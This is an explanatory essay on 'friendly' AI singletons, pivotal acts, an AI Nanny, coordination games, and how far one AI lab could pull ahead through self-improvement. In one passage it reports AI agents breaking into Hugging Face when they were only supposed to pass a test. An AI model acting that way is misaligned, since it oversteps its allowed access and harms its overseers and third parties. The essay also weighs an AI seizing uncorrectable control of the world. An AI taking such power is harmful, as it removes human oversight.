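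Neyman's AI would prevent invasions and large-scale biological attacks but leave ordinary murders to national police. It would either stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might undo its work or inspect such an AI to make sure it was safe. It would keep improving itself so that other people's AIs could safely become more capable too. Neyman also wants it to prevent extortion between countries, early land grabs in space, and lock-in, where the world's main features become fixed for a very long time. The world's major powers could decide by consensus to change its duties or retire it.

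The list of duties has already grown well beyond keeping the peace, and even the basic ones require political choices. Neyman accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, so "no invasions" is less simple than it sounds. One commenter pointed out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail. If the AI bans war, a country's bargaining position depends on what happens instead. Existing property rights might settle this on Earth, but nobody owns the stars, so the rules would have to favour somebody's claim or postpone all of them.

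These senses of "friendly" can overlap. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI following humanity's extrapolated wishes would set a small number of background rules that people could learn and understand, and would not manage the details of anyone's life. That AI might look much like Neyman's, except that its rules would come from those wishes rather than from negotiation among today's powerful governments.

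### Believing someone else's promise

Outsiders usually can't tell which sense of "friendly" a project has in mind. This came up in the comments on *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?* (PhilGoetz, 2009), a LessWrong post about whether Americans would vote to build a singleton. DanArmak argued that any powerful group would try to stop any other group from building one, because allowing it would mean giving up its own independence forever. Vladimir_Nesov replied that even if someone else built it, a singleton friendly to humans in general would be better than a serious risk of extinction.

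DanArmak agreed, but asked how likely the singleton was to be friendly to everyone and not just its creators, and how anyone could ensure that they didn't make a fatal mistake. He imagined a secretive government or startup that promises to benefit all mankind but refuses inspection for fear of competitors. He predicted most governments would bomb the project or seize its technology.

Both of them have a point, because they compare the project with different alternatives. Say an outsider values a singleton friendly to everyone at 100, one friendly only to its makers at 20, and a fatal mistake at 0. If the chances of these results are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, letting the project go ahead has an expected value of 48. An outsider who values a world where the project has been stopped at 50 would prefer to stop it. But if a more careless project would then take its place, the stopped world might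 be worth only 30, and the outsider should let the project continue. Inspection could also make going ahead the better choice. If it raised the chance of a singleton friendly to everyone to 60 per cent and lowered the chance of one friendly only to its makers to 20, the expected value would rise to 64.

DanArmak doubted that ordinary openness would be enough. He thought a project open enough to satisfy most people would be so open that separate groups would no longer exist.

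The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar worry in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, saying that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded like a declaration of total war. Another commenter answered that if the AI treats its makers' allies and everyone else alike, outsiders lose nothing by staying out of the alliance and have no reason to see it as an enemy. That is a good answer for people who believe the promise of equal treatment, but it doesn't reassure a government that doubts the promise, or one that understands it and wants to keep its own power.

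### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not, but calls it an open question and gives no figure.

One of his reasons is historical. People have gone from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have regional alliances and international institutions. If this continues, the last step is a single agency for the whole world. But the trend is less smooth than this suggests, because the number of independent states has risen even as international institutions have grown. The United Nations started with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

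Technology could also help a singleton form. Better surveillance, communications and AI, along with reliable lie detection, would make it easier to control a large territory, and a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might give one group a decisive lead. Bostrom notes that cryptography, by contrast, makes strong central control harder.

People might also come to want a singleton if problems that need global coordination become more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. But if a singleton's drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits, well-informed people may resist it successfully.

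Someone can accept the hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form and still think that one is very unlikely this century. Suppose that in each century there is a 2 per cent chance that a singleton forms and a 1 per cent chance that something rules it out for good, because people die out or spread too far across space for anyone to control them all. The singleton then comes first about 67 per cent of the time. As in the card example, making both chances ten times smaller would lengthen the wait without changing those odds.

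Bostrom's hypothesis is a prediction, not an endorsement, and he says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry adds that one might wipe out civilisation as soon as it came to power. A peaceful world republic would fit the hypothesis, and so would an AI that killed everyone and then ruled an empty solar system. The usual reason for wanting a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot.

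## How a friendly singleton would solve coordination problems

A coordination problem is a situation in which each actor's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. Suppose two AI developers must each choose between Safe, which means testing a new system fully, and Fast, which means releasing it untested. Their payoffs are:

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Safe | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
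| A chooses Fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B chooses Safe, A gets 4 from Fast and 3 from Safe. If B chooses Fast, A gets 2 from Fast and 1 from Safe. Fast is better for A either way, so in game theory terms it dominates Safe. B is in the same position, so both choose Fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both chose Safe. Explaining this to them doesn't help, because each would still do worse by switching to Safe alone.

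Now suppose that an inspector catches a Fast developer with probability q and imposes a penalty of F. Choosing Fast now pays 4 − qF against a Safe rival and 2 − qF against a Fast one, while Safe still pays 3 and 1. Safe therefore dominates once

qF > 1.

If the inspector catches half of the offenders, the penalty must be more than 2. A developer that can lose at most 5 will choose Safe only if its chance of being caught is above one in five.

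The inspector also has to cover both developers. If A's government sets qF at 2 and B's government does nothing, A chooses Safe and B chooses Fast. A then gets 1 and B gets 4, whereas each got 2 before the law. A government that foresees this has a reason not to pass the law, so the governments are in much the same game as the developers.

The penalty must also come before the offender becomes too powerful to punish. Suppose the inspector catches half of the offenders, but 60 per cent of those it catches are already too powerful. The necessary penalty then rises from 2 to 5. If cheating always made a developer too powerful to punish, no penalty would work.

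A singleton could avoid both problems, because its rules would apply to everyone and no developer could outgrow it. Bostrom argues that all possible singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton might use that ability badly, since it could just as easily punish developers for choosing Safe. But if it were friendly and credibly threatened to punish developers for not choosing Safe, both would choose Safe and neither would be punished.

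### The problems on Bostrom's list

Bostrom names four coordination problems that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards a future that nobody would want.

#### Arms races

Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war. If two rival countries each spend $100 billion a year on weapons, they could both cut their spending to $10 billion and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, but neither can safely make the cut alone.

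A race to build AGI could be worse, because a country might expect to lose everything if it came second. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's argument that a country losing such a race might launch a nuclear attack, even if it expected the retaliation to kill most of its people. Miller thinks every country would benefit from a treaty but most would break it, because they could hide their AGI projects.

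A singleton could remove the motive for the race, since no country could gain supremacy by winning it. The singleton would still have to find secret projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less pessimistic than Miller about finding them, because advanced research usually needs large investments that even fairly limited surveillance might detect.

#### The race for the stars

Space colonisation could also become a race, as Hanson described in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists settle at a star, use its resources to grow, and launch "seeds", which travel further out and start new colonies. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch and how fast to send them.

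Hanson argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, the colonies at the frontier will eventually be those whose ancestors spread fastest, whatever most colonists want. Selection therefore favours fast spreading, even if it uses up resources that almost everyone would have preferred to save.

In an invented example, careful colonists stay at each star for 100 years and use a tenth of its resources, while hasty colonists stay for 50 years and use everything. The journey to the next star takes 20 years, so the careful colonists advance one star every 120 years and the hasty ones advance one every 70. After 8,400 years, the careful colonists are 70 stars from home and the hasty ones are 120 stars away. If both follow the same route, the careful colonists find only stars that the hasty ones have already used up, even if just one colony in a thousand was hasty at the start.

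No colony can solve the problem by slowing down, because others will take the stars it leaves. A singleton could limit how much colonists burn and divide the stars before anyone sets out. It would have to act early and build its rules into the ships or the colonists themselves, because a message to a colony 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive.

How much this race would waste depends on how many resources colonies need to expand quickly. If a colony can launch its seeds with a millionth of a star's resources, the race would still determine who owns the stars, but it would leave most of each star's resources for other uses.

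#### Extreme inequality

One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom's remedy is to set up a singleton before anyone has that advantage. The singleton could then share the benefits more fairly.

The timing of an agreement to share wealth matters a lot. Suppose three powers are racing for 90 units of wealth, each with a one-in-three chance of taking all of it. They could instead agree to take 30 each. If each power values an amount of wealth at its square root, the race is worth about 3.2 to each and the agreement about 5.5, so all three should want to sign. Once one of them is clearly winning, it no longer has a selfish reason to sign.

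If a single project built a friendly singleton, that project would be the group with the decisive advantage, so the singleton would not be such an agreement. The project's AI would solve the problem only if it treated outsiders as well as it treated its makers.

#### Evolution without a plan

Competition can also change the world in ways that almost no one chose. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example of a major change brought about by competitive pressure.

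Future minds could change much faster than farming societies did. Sotala and Yampolskiy review several possibilities involving uploads (human minds running on computers). Hanson expects employers to copy uploads who work well and agree to be copied. Over time, most uploads might accept deletion as long as another copy of them survived. Bostrom suggests that people could hand over so many skills to unconscious software that they stopped experiencing anything, and could then outcompete everyone who had refused. Humour, love and parenting, which helped our ancestors survive, might not help an upload.

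A group whose wealth grows slightly faster than everyone else's will eventually own most of the world's wealth if the advantage lasts. Suppose that 99 per cent of the world's wealth belongs to people who spend some of their income on music and friendship, and that their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to a group that spends nothing on such things, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The second group will own most of the world's wealth after about 471 years. If AI raises the growth rates to 50 and 60 per cent, this will take about 71 years.

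Bostrom proposes that a singleton could reshape the "fitness function", changing which traits help a group grow. In this example, a tax that lowered the second group's growth from 3 to 2 per cent would keep the two groups' shares of wealth constant, and a higher tax would shrink the second group's share. One country could not do this alone, because the second group could move abroad.

Competition might be less destructive than this suggests. People who love music could give up concerts for a thousand years to expand as fast as their competitors, then enjoy concerts afterwards. Selection would then favour patience, which is compatible with many values. But the plan works only if these people, or the AIs acting for them, still love music a thousand years later.

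### Does preventing value drift require a singleton?

Value drift is a gradual change in what people or their successors want. Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) questioned the plan by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to have a small team build a Friendly AI. In the comments, Dai and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what would happen if AI improved too slowly for one project to get far ahead of the others.

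Dai thought competition would then cause value drift, and that this "can only be prevented by building a singleton". He doubted that humanity would build one in time. Before it did, people's values might have drifted a long way, or colonists might have spread too far for anyone to control them all.

Christiano replied that singletons and value drift were mostly separate issues. He saw the main task as passing on values that are hard to write down, which people can try to do whether or not one agency controls the world.

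Dai explained that he meant drift in humanity as a whole, which can happen even if no individual changes. People who think their values are easy to put into a machine, as they might if they want to fill the universe with simple pleasure, can use a new AI as soon as it works. People with more complicated values must first make sure that the AI will respect those values. People who care only about the near future, perhaps because they want academic fame, also don't have to wait.

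Christiano accepted that if people could not keep control of AIs, a singleton could help by blocking the technology. But a singleton could block any dangerous technology, and he thought its ability to do so was far from proof that nothing else would work.

Dai answered that his argument only required control to take time, not to be impossible. He expected AI to advance in spurts, with new designs that needed new safety methods, so researchers could not do all the safety work in advance. After each spurt, careful people would fall behind while they made the new system safe. Even if the law protected everything they already owned on Earth, most new wealth would go to people who hadn't waited, or to uncontrolled AIs.

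Suppose, for example, that careful and careless groups each own half of the world's wealth, and each new AI system doubles its user's wealth every three months. The careful group needs six months to make each new system safe, and its wealth does not grow during that time, while the careless group's wealth quadruples. The careful group's share falls to 20 per cent after one new system, 6 per cent after two and less than 2 per cent after three.

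If research halves the delay each time, from six months to three and so on, the delays never add up to more than a year, and the careful group's share never falls below about 6 per cent. If the first delay is three months, the group's share stays above 20 per cent. Safety research can therefore limit this drift without a singleton, but only if the delays shrink quickly enough.

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about work that speeds up both safety research and AI. Christiano would tentatively support it if it brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as AI, and clearly support it at ten times as much. He took Dai to mean that it would be a loss at any ratio.

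Dai's mechanism is plausible, and Christiano's point about passing on values does not rule it out, because a person might preserve her own values perfectly and still lose nearly all her influence. But Dai's "only" is too strong. According to Assadi, even without a world government, strong coordination among several powers or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop competitive pressures. Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these three.

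### How one success could be enough

The case for having one project build the singleton has five premises:

1. One project builds a Friendly AI.
2. It does so before anyone builds an unFriendly AI of similar power.
3. Its lead becomes decisive.
4. The AI stops unsafe rivals.
5. It stays friendly.

If all five are true, no other developer has to adopt any safety countermeasure. Yudkowsky's first-mover effect makes the argument more plausible, because it means a small lead could be decisive.

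The chance that the whole plan works is the product of the chances of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true. Five premises at 0.9 each give 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Five at 0.7 each give about 0.17. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than to succeed even if each premise is probably true.

Multiplying overall chances instead of conditional ones is an easy mistake. Suppose that takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the lead becomes decisive 90 per cent of the time and the AI stops its rivals 95 per cent of the time. In a slow takeoff, the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. The averages are 55 and 67.5 per cent, which multiply to 37 per cent. But a decisive lead is evidence that the takeoff was fast, so the chance of stopping rivals given such a lead is 85 per cent, and the chance of both is 47 per cent.

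The consequences of failure depend on which premise is false. If the lead never becomes decisive, the world still has one Friendly AI among its rivals, and it may help with defence. If the AI takes control and then doesn't stay friendly, it may be impossible to correct. If each premise has a probability of 0.7, this second kind of failure happens 7 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for complete success.

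#### Where safety research helps

Safety research bears most directly on building a Friendly AI and keeping it friendly. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss one method, formal verification, in which an AI must prove that a change to its own code will preserve its goals before making it. They think researchers should attempt this because no other method could give high confidence, but they warn that it may be impossible. A proof is also reliable only if its assumptions are true. Attackers have broken some communication methods that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs did not match how people used the methods in practice.

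Safety research does much less to make a lead decisive. Whether a lead is decisive depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how close the rivals are. Safety research can help a little with stopping rivals, for instance by helping developers build an AI that can shut down a dangerous project without hurting bystanders.

Safety research may reduce a project's chance of finishing first. Suppose each of the plan's five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and research raises the chances of building a Friendly AI and of keeping it friendly to 90 per cent. The chance of complete success rises from 17 to 28 per cent. If the extra work also lowers the chance of finishing first from 70 to 50 per cent, the chance of complete success is only 20 per cent. If the chance of finishing first falls below about 42 per cent, the plan is less likely to succeed than without the research. Methods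 that take little time avoid this problem, and so do published methods that slow every project equally.

In the discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, someone speaking for MIRI said the most obvious definition of success was constructing a Friendly AI. That definition covers the first premise, so it is a reasonable definition of success for the world only if the other four premises are very likely once the first is true.

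Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, contrasts a world dominated by a single AI with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. He argues that if a single AI will dominate, alignment is almost the only thing that matters. He thinks people have studied the world of many AIs too little.

#### Knowing that the AI is Friendly

Dai's main objection to MIRI's plan concerns the first premise. Designing a Friendly AI involves philosophical assumptions, some of which the AI might apply to the world permanently once it took control. Yet philosophers have almost never all agreed on the answer to an important question. One comment quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, who typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on major questions.

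Another commenter thought this comparison was unfair, because when philosophers make enough progress on a problem, people start to call it science. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones whose solutions people could check by experiment or mathematical proof. He didn't think the problems in designing a Friendly AI were like that.

Yudkowsky expected the answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page once people cleared up their confusions. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with an unsolved yes-or-no question in mathematics. Dai worried more that MIRI would find wrong answers and believe they were right than that it would fail to find answers.

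Christiano doubted that anyone had to solve these problems first. He thought developers could aim to build an AI that pursued what people would want if they had thought for longer, or one that left its owners in control and able to make further choices. Dai replied that "remain in control" is hard to define, because a powerful AI inevitably influences people's choices.

Christiano's approach seems better for an AI that people can still correct, since its makers would not need to get every philosophical question right at the start. Dai's objection is more serious for a singleton, which might be impossible to correct. A project could reduce the danger by designing the singleton to accept correction, but it would still have to decide who may correct it.

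#### Why the enforcers must include safe AIs

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that only safe AGIs could restrain powerful unsafe ones, so laws and treaties don't remove the need to build a safe AGI. They add that if a few AGIs took control in a hard takeoff, existing institutions would have no time to absorb AGIs gradually, but the right design for a safe AGI might still lead to a good outcome. They therefore think it is better to concentrate on creating safe AGIs.

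Some countermeasures, such as confining an AGI to a restricted environment where it can do little harm, don't contribute to enforcement. Sotala and Yampolskiy think confinement could help a cautious team develop an AGI, but they say it doesn't solve the wider problem because it doesn't stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.

This argument is strongest once powerful unsafe AGIs already exist. Before then, human inspectors with ordinary software could check who was buying large numbers of chips, and police could close a data centre. A government might restrain AI developers this way for years without a safe AGI, though doing so would get harder if the necessary computing power became cheap.

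### Smaller versions of the plan

A singleton that ran the world well forever would be extremely difficult to design. People have proposed AIs that would do less, or do it for a shorter time.

#### An AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, this would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with powerful surveillance systems and a very large force of robots. It would help end disease, poverty and involuntary death, and it would stop people from developing technologies that could threaten humanity, including more advanced AGIs.

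The Nanny would rule for a fixed period to give people time to design a better AGI, then hand control of the world to that system. The delay would be valuable if researchers used it well, but it would not solve the original problem, since someone would still have to make sure the successor was safe before the deadline. A fixed deadline could also force a handover before the successor was ready.

Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt acknowledged several difficulties. The Nanny would have to come to power ethically, and it might behave unpredictably despite its makers' efforts. It might also be harder to build than an AGI that improved itself without limit, in which case someone else could build the more dangerous system first.

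Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the Nanny would need precisely specified goals in order to stop other AGIs without harming people. They aren't sure these goals would be any easier to define than those of an AGI that acted freely. They think the idea is promising, but that it's unclear whether it can work.

#### A single pivotal act

A "pivotal act" is a single action that greatly improves humanity's long-term prospects, usually by preventing other people from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky has used the example of an AI that makes tiny machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He said he would not actually choose this act.

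This approach is attractive because the AI would need to do only one job. Its makers could then switch it off, and they would not have to give it a complete account of human values. But destroying every GPU without hurting anyone is very complicated, and an AI capable of it could do a great deal of damage if its makers had made a mistake.

The benefit of a pivotal act might also be temporary. If companies could rebuild their chip factories in ten years, the act would delay the danger by only about ten years unless governments then agreed to keep it from returning. Objections to a private group seizing this much power apply to a pivotal act as well as to a permanent singleton.

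One clear advantage of shorter plans is that the AI has less time to become unsafe. Suppose a dominant AI has a 1 per cent chance of becoming unsafe in any year. Its chance of staying safe throughout would be about 99.92 per cent for a one-month pivotal act, 61 per cent for a Nanny that rules for 50 years, and 1 in 23,000 for a singleton that rules for 1,000 years.

#### A minimal enforcer

A minimal enforcer would last indefinitely but would enforce only a few rules. Bostrom's nearly undetectable singleton is one version, and Neyman's night-watchman AI is a more detailed one. In the Safe/Fast game, such an enforcer would only have to keep qF above 1 for every developer, not decide what the developers built or who became rich.

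Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that machines could inspect countries for treaty violations, with unlimited access to state secrets but no ability to report anything except a violation. Countries might accept such inspectors more readily than foreign officials, and the inspections could help establish a singleton that regulated AI. Goertzel and Pitt discuss a network of AGIs that would police other AGIs and prevent any of them from suddenly gaining too much power.

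Even a few rules can be hard to apply. Goertzel and Pitt point out that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, so an enforcer told to stop unauthorised AGI projects would sometimes punish harmless ones. Suppose it penalises a Safe developer by mistake with probability w. Safe now dominates only if

(q − w)F > 1.

If the chance of catching a Fast developer (q) is 0.5 and the chance of mistakenly punishing a Safe one (w) is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 2.5, instead of 2 when there are no mistakes. Both developers then choose Safe, but mistaken penalties reduce their average payoff from 3 to about 2.75, which is still better than the 2 they get from racing. If w is 0.3, the penalty must exceed 5 and their average payoff falls below 1.5, so they would be better off with no enforcer. In this game, enforcement leaves the developers better off only if the chance of punishing a Safe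 developer is less than half the chance of catching a Fast one.

The smaller versions also solve fewer of Bostrom's problems:

| Version | How long it acts | Arms races | Race for the stars | Extreme inequality | Harmful evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full friendly singleton | Indefinitely | Prevents them | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| AI Nanny | A fixed period | Prevents them until the handover | Could delay it until the handover | Reduces poverty until the handover | Could slow it until the handover |
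| Pivotal act | Once | Delays the AI race | No direct effect | Could stop a rival from taking over | Little lasting effect |
| Minimal enforcer | Indefinitely | Prevents them | Prevents it only if the rules cover space | Prevents conquest, but not gaps in wealth | Little effect |

The last column matters most to anyone who shares Dai's worry. An enforcer that banned only war and dangerous AI projects would not stop careless groups from growing faster legally and peacefully, so careful people could still lose almost all their influence. To prevent this, the enforcer would need power over taxes, growth or when people may use new AI systems, and it would then no longer be minimal.

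## Whether one AI is likely to become dominant

Even the smallest version of the plan, a single pivotal act, needs an AI that rivals cannot stop. To build one, a project must first get ahead of the others. Its AI must then improve fast enough to keep or widen that lead. Finally, the project must turn the lead into power over its rivals before they catch up or interfere.

A lead of a few months is worth more when everyone is moving quickly. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, reports that the length of task AI agents can complete by themselves doubles every four months. If two projects keep up that pace and one is three months ahead, its AI can complete tasks 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as long as its rival's can, such as a ten-hour job instead of a six-hour one. That advantage might win a lot of customers, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to take over the world. The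 ratio also stays at 1.7 for as long as both projects keep up the same pace.

The lead behaves differently if an AI's growth rate depends on how capable it already is. Let C be capability and g a constant, and suppose that

growth rate = g × C^p.

The growth rate stays constant if p is zero, rises as AIs improve if p is positive, and falls if p is negative because progress gets harder. In the table, the first doubling takes about four months, and a rival follows the leader's path three months later. The figures show how many times more capable the leader is than the rival.

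| Months since the leader started | Every doubling takes four months (p = 0) | Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last (p ≈ 0.42) | Each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last (p ≈ −0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 28 | 1.4 |

When better AIs improve faster, a three-month delay turns into an enormous gap, even though the rival does everything the leader did. The curve for this case reaches infinity after 16 months, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips or data would stop the growth before then. The leader might be 4 or 28 times ahead at that point, and the rival would start to catch up.

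Much therefore depends on whether p is positive. It also matters whether the rival can copy the leader's progress or has to make all its own.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about both points on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. Better software might help its engineers design better chips, for example, which then run better software. UberTool keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed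 the world economy's growth rate.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

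Yudkowsky thought that AI, unlike Engelbart's tools, could improve the system that does the thinking. Science and writing have made people far more productive, but our brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to redesign itself, so one gain could make every later gain easier. In the table's terms, he expected p to be positive. He did not think rapidly diminishing returns would prevent this, because evolution had produced humans under roughly constant pressure without needing exponentially more time for each step.

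Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, and that it covered how fast capability would grow but not, so far, how unequally competitors would share the growth. The second objection seems to identify the more important gap in Yudkowsky's case, because if every project speeds up together, the world may change very fast and still have no dominant AI.

Hanson's historical evidence was about this inequality. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less difference between winners and losers. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

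Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what lets a winner pull far ahead. Hanson's list included designs that depend on a few crucial choices, resources that are easy to seize and defend, and earlier wins that make the next one easier. He also listed factors that keep the lead small, such as leaks, shared standards and companies that buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few items, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They disagreed about which items would matter most for AI.

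*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how AI progress can feed on itself, much as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. In this model, improvements shared or leaked between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is.

Suppose that 10 units of improvement at either of two laboratories lead to 6 more units there and 5 at its rival in the next generation. If laboratory A starts with a gain of 10, the next generation brings 6 to A and 5 to B, and the one after that brings 6.1 to A and 6.0 to B. The total rises from 10 to 11 to 12.1, while A's advantage shrinks from 10 to 1 to 0.1. If A instead kept all the gains, the total would rise just as fast, but A's advantage would grow to 11 and then 12.1. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about self-improvement and Hanson right about who benefits.

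#### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single agent that could become dominant. He pictured a growing collection of services, each with a limited job such as designing chips, writing software or testing it. Together these services could automate AI research, so progress could be very fast without any agent rewriting itself or pursuing its own long-term goals. People could combine services for large tasks and would not need to put one agent in charge.

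Some of this has come true. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. But today's agents are mostly copies of a few general-purpose models, not the separate specialists Drexler had in mind. Agents can also act outside the limited jobs they are given, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did when they were only supposed to pass a test. And even if every service stayed within its job, a company that owned all the best ones might dominate its rivals, though people would be in charge rather than an AI.

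### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index of general ability for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that the lead had changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at just over three months.

If capability doubles every four months and a rival is seven weeks behind the leader, the leader is only about 1.3 times as capable. Laboratories keep the lead somewhat longer than individual models do, because a laboratory's new model sometimes overtakes its old one. Globaia counts 12 changes of leader between laboratories since early 2024, so a laboratory has kept the lead for roughly three months on average.

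Other comparisons also show a close race. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another in ratings based on people's comparisons of models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that in November the two companies posted claimed proofs of the same 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart. The timing doesn't prove that their systems are equal, since one company may have hurried to publish when it heard about the other's proof.

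The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's lead on Epoch's index really has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. The frequent changes of leader are better evidence for his conclusion.

Countries keep their leads longer than companies do. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. At one doubling every four months, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 3.4 and a fourteen-month lead is a factor of about 11. If the American government combined its companies' work into one project, this longer lead would matter more than the seven-week lead between companies.

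These figures come largely from released models, so a company could be further ahead in private. They also come from a period when people still directed most AI research, and people change jobs and talk to one another. The figures are good evidence against a lasting lead under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about a race in which one company's AI does the research and only that company can use it.

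### How far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic, a leading AI company, says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint, "led" means that the AI could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because people may have kept the hardest decisions.

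Anthropic gave METR extensive access for an outside study, and METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI, reports two objections to the study. Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version, which makes the result hard to check. Anthropic's spending on computing power has also grown faster than its models' capabilities, so that spending may explain much of the improvement.

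If only one company doubled its speed of progress, it would gain a large lead. Suppose two companies start level, and one's AI doubles in capability every two months while the other's doubles every four. After a year, the faster company's AI would be eight times as capable as the other's.

But so far the acceleration has not been confined to Anthropic. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, according to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist. Nobody has shown, though, that the acceleration is equally strong at all three companies.

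#### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would speed up without more staff or chips. It would do so if three elasticities multiply to more than 1: the effect of better AI on research effort, of research effort on algorithms, and of better algorithms on the next AI. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

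Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's index to estimate the threshold for sustained acceleration. With computing power fixed, gaining one point on the index requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. The team assumes that 15 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, a one-point gain can sustain further acceleration only if it raises research effort by about 15 per cent.

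The current figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, in which case the true gain per point would be even lower.

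However, the recent return can be higher than the average. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is too rough to show whether the return is just below the threshold or just above it.

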